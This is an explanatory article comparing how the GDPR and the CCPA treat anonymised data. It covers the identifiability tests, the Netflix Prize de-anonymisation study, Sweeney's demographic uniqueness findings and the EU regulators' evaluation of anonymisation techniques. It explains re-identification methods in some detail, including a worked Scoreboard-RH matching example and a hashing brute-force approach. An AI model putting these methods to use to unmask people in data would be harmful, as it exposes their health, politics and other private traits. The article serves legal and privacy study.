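# When Data Stops Being Personal: Anonymisation and Re-identification under the GDPR and the CCPA

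## What the two laws regulate and why identifiability decides it

Anonymisation means altering data about people until nobody can tell whom it concerns. Re-identification reverses this by linking a record without a name back to a person. Hospitals, companies and statistical offices anonymise data so that they can share or study it, and because much privacy law stops applying to data that nobody can tie to a person.

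Two influential laws work this way. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data from an office in the EU, and to many outside the EU that sell to people there or track their behaviour. It protects only living people and does not cover private households or national security. The State of California's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, or CCPA, dates from 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. It protects California residents, and only against for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds. The California Attorney General's consumer guide, *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, lists these as revenue above $25 million a year (a figure the state adjusts), trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 residents or households, or half of all revenue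 from selling such information.

Under both laws, the first question is whether someone can tie the information to a person. If so, the holder has many duties in the EU. The holder needs one of six legal grounds for using the data, such as consent or a contract (Article 6 of the GDPR). The people concerned can demand a copy (Article 15) and in many cases erasure (Article 17). If the data leaks, the holder must normally tell the authorities within 72 hours, and must also tell the people concerned when the risk to them is high (Articles 33 and 34).

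None of these rules apply to anonymous data. A holder may keep it forever, publish it, sell it or use it for a purpose nobody had in mind when the data was collected. The European Data Protection Board, which unites the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, that freedom from the GDPR allows "greater freedom of use", which is why it matters that holders anonymise properly. The board adds that anonymising is itself a use of personal data, so the holder needs a legal ground for that step too.

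California's duties are lighter, so whether data is identifiable matters less there. A resident can ask a business what information it holds about her, have it corrected or deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. But a business may sell an adult's information until she objects, whereas in the EU it needs a legal ground before the sale starts. State enforcers handle most violations, and consumers can sue only after certain thefts of unencrypted and unredacted data. Section 1798.145 of the CCPA leaves businesses free to use, keep, sell or disclose deidentified information, California's term for data that is no longer tied to a person. A business need not re-identify such data to answer someone's request.

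Under both laws, the organisation holding the data first judges whether it is personal, and it has an interest in the answer. If it wrongly classifies someone's record as anonymous, that person will seldom learn of the mistake, because the organisation will also assume it has no duty to inform them.

### The European wording, old and new

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. Under the article, a person can be identified directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or traits of their body, genes, mind, finances, culture or social life. A list with no names on it can therefore consist entirely of personal data.

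Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation, a technique that falls short of anonymisation. The holder processes personal data so that it "can no longer be attributed to a specific data subject" (the person the data concerns) without additional information, which the holder must store separately and protect. Typically, codes replace the names in a file, and the list matching codes to names is kept secure elsewhere.

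Pseudonymisation lowers the risk to people and, according to Recital 28 of the GDPR, can help organisations meet their duties under the law. Those duties still apply to pseudonymised data, because Recital 26 treats it as information on an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to trace it back to that person. The older EU law had no category for pseudonymised data, and Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight (2016), in *Anonymous data v Personal data*, thought that adding one made the GDPR seem even more restrictive than its predecessor.

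How hard must identification be before a person stops being identifiable? The articles give no answer. The test stands in Recital 26, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide courts in reading them, though recitals create no duties of their own. It runs in steps:

1. One takes account of "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", to identify the person, directly or indirectly.
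2. Those means count whether they lie with the controller (the party that decides why and how to process the data) or with "another person".
3. To see which means are reasonably likely, one looks at "all objective factors". The recital mentions the cost of identification and the time it takes, and it brings in both "the available technology at the time of the processing and technological developments".
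4. If nobody is identifiable after all that, the information is anonymous and the principles of data protection do not apply to it, even where the data started out as personal.

The recital sets a standard of likelihood and does not use the word "irreversible". In the European Commission's public explanation, *Definitions of "personal data" and "processing"*, however, the process "must be irreversible" for data to be truly anonymised. A procedure that somebody could reverse with ten years' work and a fortune therefore fails the Commission's standard but may well pass the recital's.

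The third step also means that the answer can change over time. As methods get cheaper and more datasets become available for comparison, a file that is anonymous one year can be personal data in another, even if no one changes it. The recital does not specify how far ahead a holder must look when it weighs "technological developments", and a holder that has already published its data cannot take it back.

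The GDPR repealed the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), which had a shorter version of the test, also in Recital 26. That version covered "all the means likely reasonably to be used" by the controller or by "any other person". It did not list objective factors such as cost, time and technology, and it did not mention singling out. For practical guidance on anonymising data, it pointed to codes of conduct. The directive's definition of personal data gave identification numbers and personal traits as examples of identifiers, and the GDPR added names, location data, online identifiers and genetic traits.

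These differences, such as the change from "any other person" to the less sweeping "another person", leave little room to argue that the definition's scope has changed. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the old and new definitions of personal data are essentially identical in scope and that courts must interpret them in the same way. Judgments on the directive therefore still count under the GDPR.

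*California AB 1170* (2025) restates California's test, which also depends on the word "reasonably". Information is personal if one could reasonably link it to a particular consumer or household, and deidentified if one cannot reasonably link it to a particular consumer or use it to infer something about that consumer. To qualify for the exemption, the business must also take precautions, publicly promise not to re-identify the data, and bind recipients by contract.

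### Six customers of an invented shop

A small example introduces the terms that lawyers and computer scientists use to discuss identifiability. Suppose a shop in a small town has six regular customers and keeps the following list.

| Name | Customer code | District | Birth year | Regular purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Weber | C-118 | Hillside | 1984 | Gluten-free bread |
| Tomas Lind | C-204 | Hillside | 1984 | Gluten-free bread |
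| Clara Moreau | C-377 | Hillside | 1984 | Gluten-free bread |
| Pieter Jansen | C-391 | Hillside | 1951 | Cat food |
| Ewa Zielinska | C-405 | Harbour | 1951 | Nicotine patches |
| Luis Ortega | C-552 | Harbour | 1984 | Dog food |

The name is a direct identifier because it points to one person by itself. The customer code does the same for the shop but means nothing to a stranger. District and birth year are indirect identifiers, which don't identify anyone alone but may do so together. The purchases can also be indirect identifiers for someone who stood behind Ewa at the till and saw what she bought.

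Now the shop deletes the names and locks the list of codes and names in a safe. The table is pseudonymised. Burning the list would destroy the key but might not anonymise the table, because the other columns would still be there and someone could attack them in three ways.

Singling out means distinguishing one person from everyone else in a group. Two customers were born in 1951 and two live in Harbour, but only one customer fits both descriptions. Whoever holds the table can treat that customer differently from the other five, for example by sending coupons for nicotine patches to the phone that uses the code C-405, without learning that her name is Ewa. For the European Data Protection Board, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that allows them to be treated differently.

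Linkage is the matching of records about the same person in two datasets. Suppose the town's rowing club publishes its members' names, districts and birth years, and Ewa is the only member from Harbour born in 1951. Joining the two lists on district and birth year puts her name next to the nicotine patches. If 40 people born in 1951 live in Harbour, any of them could be the shop's customer, and without other information the match has a one in 40 chance of being right. If Ewa is the only such resident, or if the attacker knows that she shops there, the match is certain. A row that is unique in a table can therefore still leave a good deal of doubt about whom it belongs to, and how much depends on facts outside the table.

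Inference means deriving something about a person that the data does not state. A neighbour knows that Anna is a customer, lives in Hillside and was born in 1984. Three rows fit, and the neighbour cannot tell which one is hers. But all three customers buy gluten-free bread, so the neighbour learns that Anna does too and may suspect that she has coeliac disease.

The shop can protect against these attacks by making the table less detailed. If it drops the codes and districts as well as the names, two rows share the birth year 1951 and four share 1984. Ewa's birth year no longer identifies her row, and the neighbour's conclusion about Anna is no longer certain but has a three in four chance of being right. However, the table also no longer shows that gluten-free bread sells in Hillside, which may have been the reason for making it. Of the three attacks, Recital 26 mentions only singling out,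 while linkage and inference come from the regulators' guidance.

### Identifiable to whom?

It is harder to decide whether data is personal when it changes hands. The shop keeps its list in the safe and sends an independent market researcher in another city a file containing only codes and purchases. The shop can look up C-405 in a minute, but the researcher has no realistic way of finding out who that is. Is the file personal data in the researcher's hands?

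Under the absolute approach, the data is personal for everyone who holds it because somebody can identify the customers. The researcher therefore needs a legal ground, must deal with requests from customers and has to report a theft. Under the relative approach, the data may be personal for one holder and not for another, so the shop keeps all its duties but the researcher may have none.

Both positions are less extreme than their names suggest. The absolute view still lets a holder disregard far-fetched means of identification, because the words "reasonably likely" apply no matter who does the identifying. Under the relative view, not having the list of names isn't enough if the researcher could buy it or get it through a legal request. The two views disagree about means that someone else has and the holder cannot obtain.

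Both sides can cite the text of the GDPR. Article 4(1) defines an identifiable person as "one who can be identified", without specifying who does the identifying. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, relied on this omission in a dispute that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025 under a parallel regulation that governs those institutions and uses the same definitions. The Supervisor argued for the absolute reading, under which data is personal if anybody can identify the person, so pseudonymised data is personal simply because the additional information exists. The words "another person" in the recital support that reading. The European Data Protection Board also supported it in the same case, warning that otherwise a controller could take data out of the law's reach by passing it to someone without the key, who might then publish it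 or send it abroad.

The other side argues that the cost and time needed to identify someone cannot be estimated without asking who is doing the work. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks and the Supervisor's opponent in the case, therefore argued that identifiability must be examined separately for each party that processes the information. The practical objection that a researcher who cannot tell which row is Ewa's cannot send her a copy of it is weaker than it looks, because Article 11 of the GDPR excuses controllers who cannot identify the people in their data from most such requests, unless the person supplies the missing information. The drafters evidently thought that a party could hold personal data without being able to tell whose it is.

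Much of the difficulty comes from two questions that the recital does not separate. The first is whose abilities count, and the recital expressly includes those of the controller and of another person. The second is for whom the result then holds, which neither the recital nor the article addresses. After rejecting the absolute approach, the Court noted that the definition does not expressly specify the relevant perspective, and it made the answer depend on the circumstances of the processing.

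## The Netflix Prize: re-identifying records with the names removed

How easily someone can identify a person in a file is partly an empirical question, and computer scientists were testing it long before the GDPR. Their best-known test used data from Netflix, then an online DVD rental service. On 2 October 2006 the company offered a million-dollar prize for improving its film recommendations. It published 100,480,507 ratings for contestants to use, with the names removed, that 480,189 subscribers had given between December 1999 and December 2005. Each rating consisted of a film, a score from one to five stars and a date.

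Netflix told the public that the file contained nothing private. It said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of that. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, doubted both safeguards. They asked acquaintances for their Netflix histories and found two of their records in the file. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings in one record and 5 of 229 in the other, too few to hide anyone. They then asked how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find her record.

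### How the matching works

The attacker in their scenario knows a few films that the subscriber has watched, roughly how much she liked them and perhaps roughly when she rated them. A chat at work could yield as much. The attacker wants the rest of her record. The algorithm, which Narayanan and Shmatikov call Scoreboard-RH, looks for it in three steps:

1. It compares the attacker's list with every record in the file. For each film that appears in both, the record earns e^(−s/1.5) + e^(−d/30) points, where s is the difference in stars and d the difference in days. An exact match earns 2 points, and a rating that is one star and 30 days off earns about 0.88. (The published formula lacks the minus signs, evidently by oversight.)
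2. It multiplies the points for each film by a weight, 1/log n, where n is the number of subscribers who rated that film. Rare films therefore count for more. The weighted points add up to the record's score.
3. It accepts the record with the highest score only if that record stands well clear of the runner-up. The gap between the two must be at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. Otherwise it reports no match.

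Suppose a colleague mentions three films, and two records in the file look promising. The numbers are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Film | Subscribers who rated it | Weight | What the colleague said | Record P | Record Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.087 | 4 stars, 10 March | not rated | 4 stars, 10 March |
| Drama | 1,000 | 0.145 | 5 stars, 2 April | 5 stars, 8 April | 5 stars, 2 April |
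| Obscure documentary | 50 | 0.256 | 2 stars, 20 April | 3 stars, 23 April | not rated |

Record P is the colleague's. She saw the blockbuster at the cinema and never rated it on Netflix, so one of the attacker's three facts is wrong, and she misremembered some details of the other two. P gets 1.82 points for the drama and 1.42 for the documentary, a total of 3.24. Record Q belongs to a stranger who matches exactly on the two better-known films and gets 4 points. Without weights, the algorithm would pick the stranger, but with them P scores 1.82 × 0.145 + 1.42 × 0.256 = 0.63 and Q scores 2 × 0.087 + 2 × 0.145 = 0.46. If the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.04, the gap is about four standard deviations, and the algorithm accepts P as the match.

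Suppose Netflix had left the colleague's record out of its sample. Q would come first, but some other subscriber with ordinary tastes might well score 0.43. The gap would then be less than one standard deviation, and the algorithm would report no match instead of selecting Q. This third step addresses Netflix's argument about the small sample. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested it by searching for a record, deleting it from the file and searching again. With enough facts about the target, the algorithm usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second time.

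### How little the attacker needs

To test the attack, the two researchers drew records at random from the file, gave the algorithm a few ratings from each with errors mixed in, and counted how often it identified the right record. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings, with dates correct to within three days, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker was left with the equivalent of about eight candidates out of almost half a million.

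Dates helped but were not essential. An attacker who had information about eight films outside the 500 most popular, and was wrong about two of them, could identify 84% of subscribers without any dates. Rating such films was common, as 90% of subscribers had rated at least five of them.

The method works because people's tastes overlap so little. For the great majority of subscribers, Narayanan and Shmatikov found nobody else in the file whose record was more than 50% similar, even when they compared only which films people had rated and ignored stars and dates. A simplified version of one of their theorems shows how many films are enough to single out a record. If every wrong record matches the right one on at most half of its films, the chance that a particular wrong record matches on all of m randomly chosen films is at most 0.5^m. The chance that any of N wrong records does so is at most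 N × 0.5^m. If N is half a million, 26 films bring that chance below 1%, and a file ten times larger would require only three or four more. These are worst-case figures, and in practice eight films were enough.

These figures assume that the attacker already has the facts. To see whether the facts could come from public sources, the researchers used the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post reviews and ratings, often under their real names. IMDb's terms of service restrict automated collection, so the researchers collected data on only about 50 users. The algorithm matched two of them to Netflix records. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the second-best for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the remaining users, the gap was at most 2.

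Nobody confirmed the two matches between Netflix records and IMDb users. The gaps between the best and second-best match scores make a coincidence very unlikely, but Narayanan and Shmatikov called the result a proof of concept that couldn't show how many IMDb users were exposed. In one of the two records they found opinions on *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Jesus of Nazareth*, which suggested the man's politics and religion, and ratings of two works with gay themes. None of this was in his public reviews. They also pointed out that the harm lasts, because once someone has linked a viewing history to a name, its owner risks being identified when discussing those films under a new alias.

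### Counting unique people

Earlier attacks had relied on demographic details. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in a file that covered 135,000 patients but left out their names and addresses. She paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where he lived, and matched it to the file on postcode, date of birth and sex.

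Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census counts of each age group in each postcode to estimate how many Americans could be singled out by postcode, sex and date of birth. About 87% of the population, 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique on these three details. The share fell to 53% when town replaced postcode, and to 18% with county. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis with the 2000 census and found 63% for postcode. Both studies estimated how many people a matching list could expose, without identifying any of them.

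In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues applied the idea to movements. They showed that four points in place and time, such as four phone calls at known hours near known antennas, single out the vast majority of people in a set of mobile phone records. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of location data to show that the risk falls only slowly as the number of people grows, in reply to scholars who had objected that the 2013 result held only for small datasets. They estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The minimum they could prove was 22%, or 87% with a fifth point. The share also varies from place to place. In Shenzhen, China, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*,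 four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers, and further points hardly raised the figure.

Netflix's argument about samples remained popular with companies and some statisticians. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) illustrate it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* with an invented insurer. The insurer publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, and an employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee's sex, postcode, birth date and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of the other 99,000 customers.

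Rocher and colleagues tested that reply by estimating how rare a combination of details is in the whole population. Their statistical model learns from the sample how common each value is and which values tend to occur together. It then estimates p, the chance that a random person has the same details as the record. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares them is (1 − p)^(n−1). For Governor Weld, this was 58%. An attacker can also guess right when two or three people share the details, so Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the file had also mentioned his five children, the chance would have been 99.8%. They estimated that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

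When Rocher and colleagues trained the model on 1% samples, about 7% of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not. That still leaves little doubt for an insurer to rely on.

Identification gets harder as the group grows, and Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) give a formula for how quickly in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Its two parameters are how much information people's details carry on average and how unevenly that information is spread. The formula predicts that a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. They tested the formula on 476 sets of measurements. When they forecast results for groups ten times larger than those measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of details and 10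 for machine-learning techniques.

Techniques that perform alike in a small group can differ widely in a large one. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one face recognition system, given a single photograph, would pick the right person from among 7.53 billion 62% of the time. A program that recognises authors by their style is about as accurate as the face recognition system among 100 people, but its accuracy falls quickly beyond 100 to 1,000. These are long extrapolations, from a million faces and 500 authors, and each applies only to the technique tested. The accuracy of a better technique would change differently with group size, which matters for the 2026 experiments that use language models to identify pseudonymous users, with the Netflix method as the baseline.

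### From unique to identified

An attacker who has found a unique row, like Ewa's in the shop's table, must still find the name in a second source and rule out an equally good match who appears in neither source. A test by Sweeney shows how many people these steps can leave unnamed. Her team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who share their genetic and health data for research. About 579 had given their postcode, date of birth and sex, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). If the census estimates applied to these volunteers, between 365 and 504 of them would be unique. Using voter rolls and other public records, Sweeney's team named 241 of the 579, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. Her precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, was therefore very high,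 but her team did not name most of the 579.

In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people, rather than only estimating the risk. The attackers correctly identified 26% of records on average, and 34% in health data. But the studies were mostly small and differed greatly, so the true average for health data could lie anywhere between 0 and 74%.

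El Emam and colleagues' main objection was that in 12 of the 14 cases the holder had not de-identified the data to an accepted standard. AOL, an internet company, for example, had published the searches of more than 650,000 users with code numbers in place of names, and journalists found one woman whose searches included her own name and her town. Their main benchmark was the "Safe Harbor" rule in US health privacy law, which requires the holder to remove 18 kinds of detail, including full dates and full postcodes. Weld's file would have failed it, and so would the Netflix file because of its dates. In the only attack on health data that met the rule, researchers correctly identified 2 people out of 15,000, or 0.013%.

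El Emam and colleagues counted the Netflix attack as 2 unverified identifications out of 50. They insisted on verification because even a perfect match can identify the wrong person if several people fit the record, a list is out of date or a clerk has mistyped a birth date.

The review's authors judged the evidence insufficient to show whether de-identification works, and a single study with a low success rate can't settle it. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, which inflates the average success rate, while people with bad motives don't publish successful ones, which lowers it. One anecdote in the review concerns a banker who looked for borrowers in a cancer registry. The review's authors also had a stake in the matter. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) disclosed in *Correction* that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics. They had already declared that all four of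 them did paid consulting on de-identification.

The Safe Harbor rule would not have made the Netflix file safe either. Even with the dates removed, an attacker who knew a handful of less popular films that a subscriber had rated could still identify most subscribers, and removing the films too would have made the file useless for the contest. Later cases suggest that attacks don't succeed only on carelessly prepared files from before 2010. Rocher and colleagues mention that researchers re-identified people in the medical records of a tenth of Australia's population six weeks after the health department published them, and that journalists found politicians in the browsing histories of three million Germans.

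### Ohm's conclusion and the replies

In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm used the computer scientists' results to argue that nearly every privacy law rested on a mistake. Privacy statutes commonly stop protecting people once the holder has deleted names and similar details, because lawmakers assumed that nobody could then identify them. Researchers had shown that they could still identify people, often with "astonishing ease". Ohm added that the damage accumulates, because an attacker can use each successful match, even one that reveals only film ratings, to make the next. He wanted lawmakers to stop sorting data into identifying and harmless kinds and instead weigh the risks and benefits of letting it circulate.

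El Emam and colleagues thought this premature, since most of the attacks had succeeded against poorly prepared data. They also warned that if de-identified health records lost their special status, researchers would need patients' consent, which would distort results because patients who consent differ from those who refuse. Hospitals would also have less reason to remove names, so a theft would expose more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* made a similar reply to Sweeney's genome test. The Forum, a Washington think tank, called the work important but did not consider it an indictment of de-identification.

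Others would keep de-identified data but control who sees it. The Netflix attack worked because anyone could download the file and compare it with IMDb. In a secure research environment, staff can stop users from bringing in a second dataset. According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 review, the academic literature describes no further method of re-identification where such controls are in place. These controls protect data shared with a few researchers but not data already published.

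Both sides can find support in the GDPR's phrase "means reasonably likely to be used". Ohm and the Netflix researchers emphasise what an attacker could do with cheap, public means, while El Emam and colleagues emphasise what attackers have done and how often they identified people correctly. In 2014, the EU's data protection authorities drew criteria for anonymisation from such attacks, leaning towards the first view.

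Looking back after a decade in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) granted that removing names can help, for instance by keeping a company's employees from peeking at a particular customer's records. But they argued that attacks only improve, and that a company has not proved its data anonymous just because it knows of no successful attack. They recommended that the law place the burden of proof on the controller, so that a company calling its data anonymous would have to show that nobody can link it to individuals. Netflix, by contrast, could publish its file on its own assurance and leave outsiders to prove it wrong.

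## The 2014 EU opinion: anonymisation as irreversible

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) was the European regulators' response to attacks like the one on Netflix. The Working Party brought together the EU's data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018. Its opinions were advisory, but the French authority was still applying this one in 2024, and the board did not publish a draft replacement until 2026.

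Under the 1995 directive, then in force, a person was identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "likely reasonably to be used". The Working Party concluded that anonymisation must prevent identification irreversibly, a word that does not appear in the directive's Recital 26. It found support in the EU's telecoms privacy rules, which require phone companies to erase call records or make them anonymous once they no longer need them. Since the law accepts either, the Working Party reasoned, anonymisation should be "as permanent as erasure" in the current state of technology. California's law does not require irreversibility and considers only what someone could reasonably do.

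Other passages are less strict. The Working Party wrote that some risk always remains, so it preferred the term "anonymisation technique" to "anonymous data". It also wrote that the question is whether identification has become "reasonably" impossible. It knew that some member states required identification to be impossible even for the holder of the data, while others required only that it be computationally difficult.

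### Three tests for six techniques

To make the standard usable, the Working Party split it into three questions. Can someone still single out a person's record? Can someone link two records about the same person or group, in one table or two? Can someone infer one detail about a person from others "with significant probability"? Two rows with the same code are linkable even if nobody learns a name, so linkability covers more than finding Ewa in the rowing club's list.

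In the Working Party's view, a process that prevented singling out, linkability and inference would withstand the most likely and reasonable means of identification. If one of these risks remained, the holder should evaluate it thoroughly, which implies that a holder that fails one of the three tests can still show that its data is anonymous. Elsewhere in the opinion, however, the Working Party wrote that an effective solution prevents everyone from doing any of the three, which makes passing all the tests a requirement.

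The table lists the Working Party's answers for the main techniques. The Working Party uses "may not" for a risk that careful use of the technique may remove.

| Technique | What the holder does | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linkability? | Is inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Replaces names with codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hashing and tokenisation | Computes a code from the name or number with a one-way formula (hashing), or puts an unrelated random or serial number in its place (tokenisation) | Yes | Yes | May not |
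| Noise addition | Alters values at random, for example so that heights are accurate only to within 10 cm | Yes | May not | May not |
| k-anonymity | Makes details coarser until at least k people share each combination | No | Yes | Yes |
| l-diversity | Also makes sure that each such group has at least l different values of the sensitive detail | No | Yes | May not |
| Differential privacy | Keeps the data and answers questions about it with a measured amount of random error | May not | May not | May not |

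Hashing is less safe than it looks, because an attacker who cannot reverse a hash function can still run it on every possible input. If the codes in a file are hashes of eight-digit patient numbers, there are only 100 million candidates, and an ordinary computer can hash them all and compare the results. Mixing in a secret key prevents this, and destroying the key afterwards makes the codes effectively random. Even then, all of a patient's rows share one code, so they can still be linked. The Working Party classed hashing and tokenisation as forms of pseudonymisation but did not explain why they should carry a lower risk of inference than pseudonymisation in general.

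Adding noise fails the first test, singling out, because each altered record still belongs to one person. The Working Party's main evidence was the Netflix file, but it overstated the findings. According to its annex, comparing the file with IMDb identified the people behind all the supposedly anonymous records, though the researchers had matched only two people.

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork set out in 2006, is applied to answers from a dataset instead of to the dataset itself. Suppose someone asks a health insurer how many employees of a large firm have diabetes, and then how many have it excluding the director. Exact answers of 312 and 311 would reveal that the director has diabetes. A differentially private system adds random error to both, so that every possible answer is almost equally likely whether or not the director's record is in the data. The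 probability of an answer with the record is at most e^ε times its probability without it, and the data holder chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the director's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The error in a count then averages about 10, which is enough to hide one person among 312.

But someone who asked the same question a hundred times and averaged the answers would cut the error to about a tenth. The data holder must therefore track the questions and eventually stop answering. The Working Party's doubts about differential privacy mostly concerned holders who add too little noise or treat each question separately.

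### Three patients with one diagnosis

A hypothetical Paris hospital publishes the records of six patients after replacing birth years with decades and cutting the last two digits from the postcodes. The table could pass the opinion's first test, singling out, and still fail its third, inference.

| Original birth year | Original postcode | Published decade | Published postcode | Published diagnosis |
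|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 75011 | 1960s | 750** | Diabetes |
| 1964 | 75012 | 1960s | 750** | Diabetes |
| 1968 | 75019 | 1960s | 750** | Diabetes |
| 1972 | 75004 | 1970s | 750** | Asthma |
| 1975 | 75006 | 1970s | 750** | Asthma |
| 1979 | 75015 | 1970s | 750** | Asthma |

Three people share each published combination of decade and postcode, so k is 3. A neighbour who knows that Marc was born in 1964, lives in Paris and was a patient at the hospital cannot tell which of three rows is his, but learns that he has diabetes because all three rows list it. If a pharmacy published a table with the same groups of three, the neighbour could also match the groups across the two tables, but any pair of rows from matching groups would have only a one in three chance of belonging to the same person.

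l-diversity would require each of the hospital's groups to contain at least two diagnoses. If two of Marc's group had diabetes and one had asthma, the neighbour's guess would have a two in three chance of being right. The improvement can be much smaller. In one of the Working Party's examples, the group of men born in 1964 contains two diagnoses, but all except one of the men had a heart attack. A refinement called t-closeness therefore requires each group to have roughly the same mix of diagnoses as the whole table, which in the hospital's table is half diabetes and half asthma.

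A table like that no longer shows that diabetes is more common among the older patients. The inference test is hard to meet without losing findings like this, because any link between a trait and an illness lets people infer something about everyone with that trait, including people who were never in the data. A data holder who applied the test literally could therefore publish little useful information.

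### Singling out as a mathematical test

In *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) reached a different conclusion about k-anonymity even on the first test. Their attacker sees only what the data holder releases and writes a description, such as "born on 15 March", which isolates someone if exactly one person in the original data fits it.

Isolating someone proves little by itself, because a blind guess often does it. Among 365 random people, the chance that exactly one has a given birthday is 365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364, or about 37%. The attacker's success rate must therefore be compared with that of a guess, which depends on how rare the description is. A description that fits one person in a billion would isolate somebody among 365 random people about once in 2.7 million tries. An attacker who succeeds far more often with such descriptions must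 have drawn them from the release. Cohen and Nissim call this predicate singling out, where a predicate is a condition that each record either meets or does not.

k-anonymity doesn't prevent it. To keep a table useful, the holder makes the details no coarser than necessary, so in a table with dozens of columns the description that a group shares can be extremely rare in the population. The attacker copies that description and adds a condition that about one person in three meets, such as a birthday between January and April. In a group of three, the chance that exactly one member meets it is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)², or 44%. For larger groups the attacker uses a rarer condition, and the chance falls towards 37%. Without the table, the chance would have been close to zero.

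Differential privacy does prevent such attacks. It limits how much a release can depend on the particular people in the data, so a description the attacker derives from it will fit those people hardly better than it fits the general population. Cohen and Nissim encouraged re-examining the Working Party's verdicts on whether singling out is still a risk, which were "no" for k-anonymity and only "may not" for differential privacy.

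Part of the disagreement is about what singling out means. The Working Party asked whether someone could pick out one row within a published group, and in Marc's group nobody can. Cohen and Nissim asked whether someone could use the published data to single out a person in the original records. Their attacker ends up with a description that probably fits exactly one patient, without learning who it is or whether the attempt worked. They point out that regulators had already accepted that singling out needs no name, for example when four places and times pick out one phone user.

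Their definition also assumes that the people in the data are a random sample and that the attacker knows nothing beyond the release. Both assumptions make the test easier to pass, so failing it is strong evidence against a technique, but passing it does not prove that data is anonymous. Releases that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. One exact count passes the test, but enough exact counts about the same people can isolate someone, and the number needed grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of people.

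### When the holder keeps the original

Event-level data has a row for each event, such as a journey or a purchase. The Working Party wrote that if a holder keeps the original event-level data and hands over part of it without names, that part is still personal data. No technique for altering the shared records could make them anonymous while the holder kept the originals. For example, a record of individual journeys stays personal "for any party" as long as anyone has access to the raw data. A statistic such as 160% more passengers on Mondays than on Tuesdays would be anonymous.

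This reasoning follows the absolute approach, which the Court of Justice later rejected. Under that approach, the data remain personal because a controller with the original can always look up whose journey it was. The Working Party applied this even to differential privacy, holding that the noisy answers are personal data as long as the holder keeps the original. Taken literally, that would stop a statistical office from publishing anonymous figures unless it destroyed its survey forms. A page after the passage on journeys, however, the Working Party said that a recipient who cannot identify anyone may use an anonymised dataset without regard to data protection law.

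Deleting the original also protects the people in the data less than the passage implies. The researchers who attacked the Netflix file and the journalists who found the woman in AOL's search logs never had the companies' original records, so both attacks would have worked just as well if the companies had erased those records.

### The dispute over zero risk

*Anonymising Personal Data* (2019) calls the opinion's demand for irreversibility and its passage on event-level data "hardly compatible with a risk-based approach". In *They Who Must Not Be Identified*, Finck and Pallas (2019) compared the definitions of anonymous data in the GDPR, the opinion and the guidance of national authorities and found significant differences. The GDPR accepts that some risk of identification may remain, while others had insisted that no risk is acceptable. After examining the techniques and two cases of personal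 data on blockchains, they concluded that a residual risk always remains. If that is right, no data made from personal data could meet a zero-risk standard, and a careful holder would have no legal advantage over a careless one.

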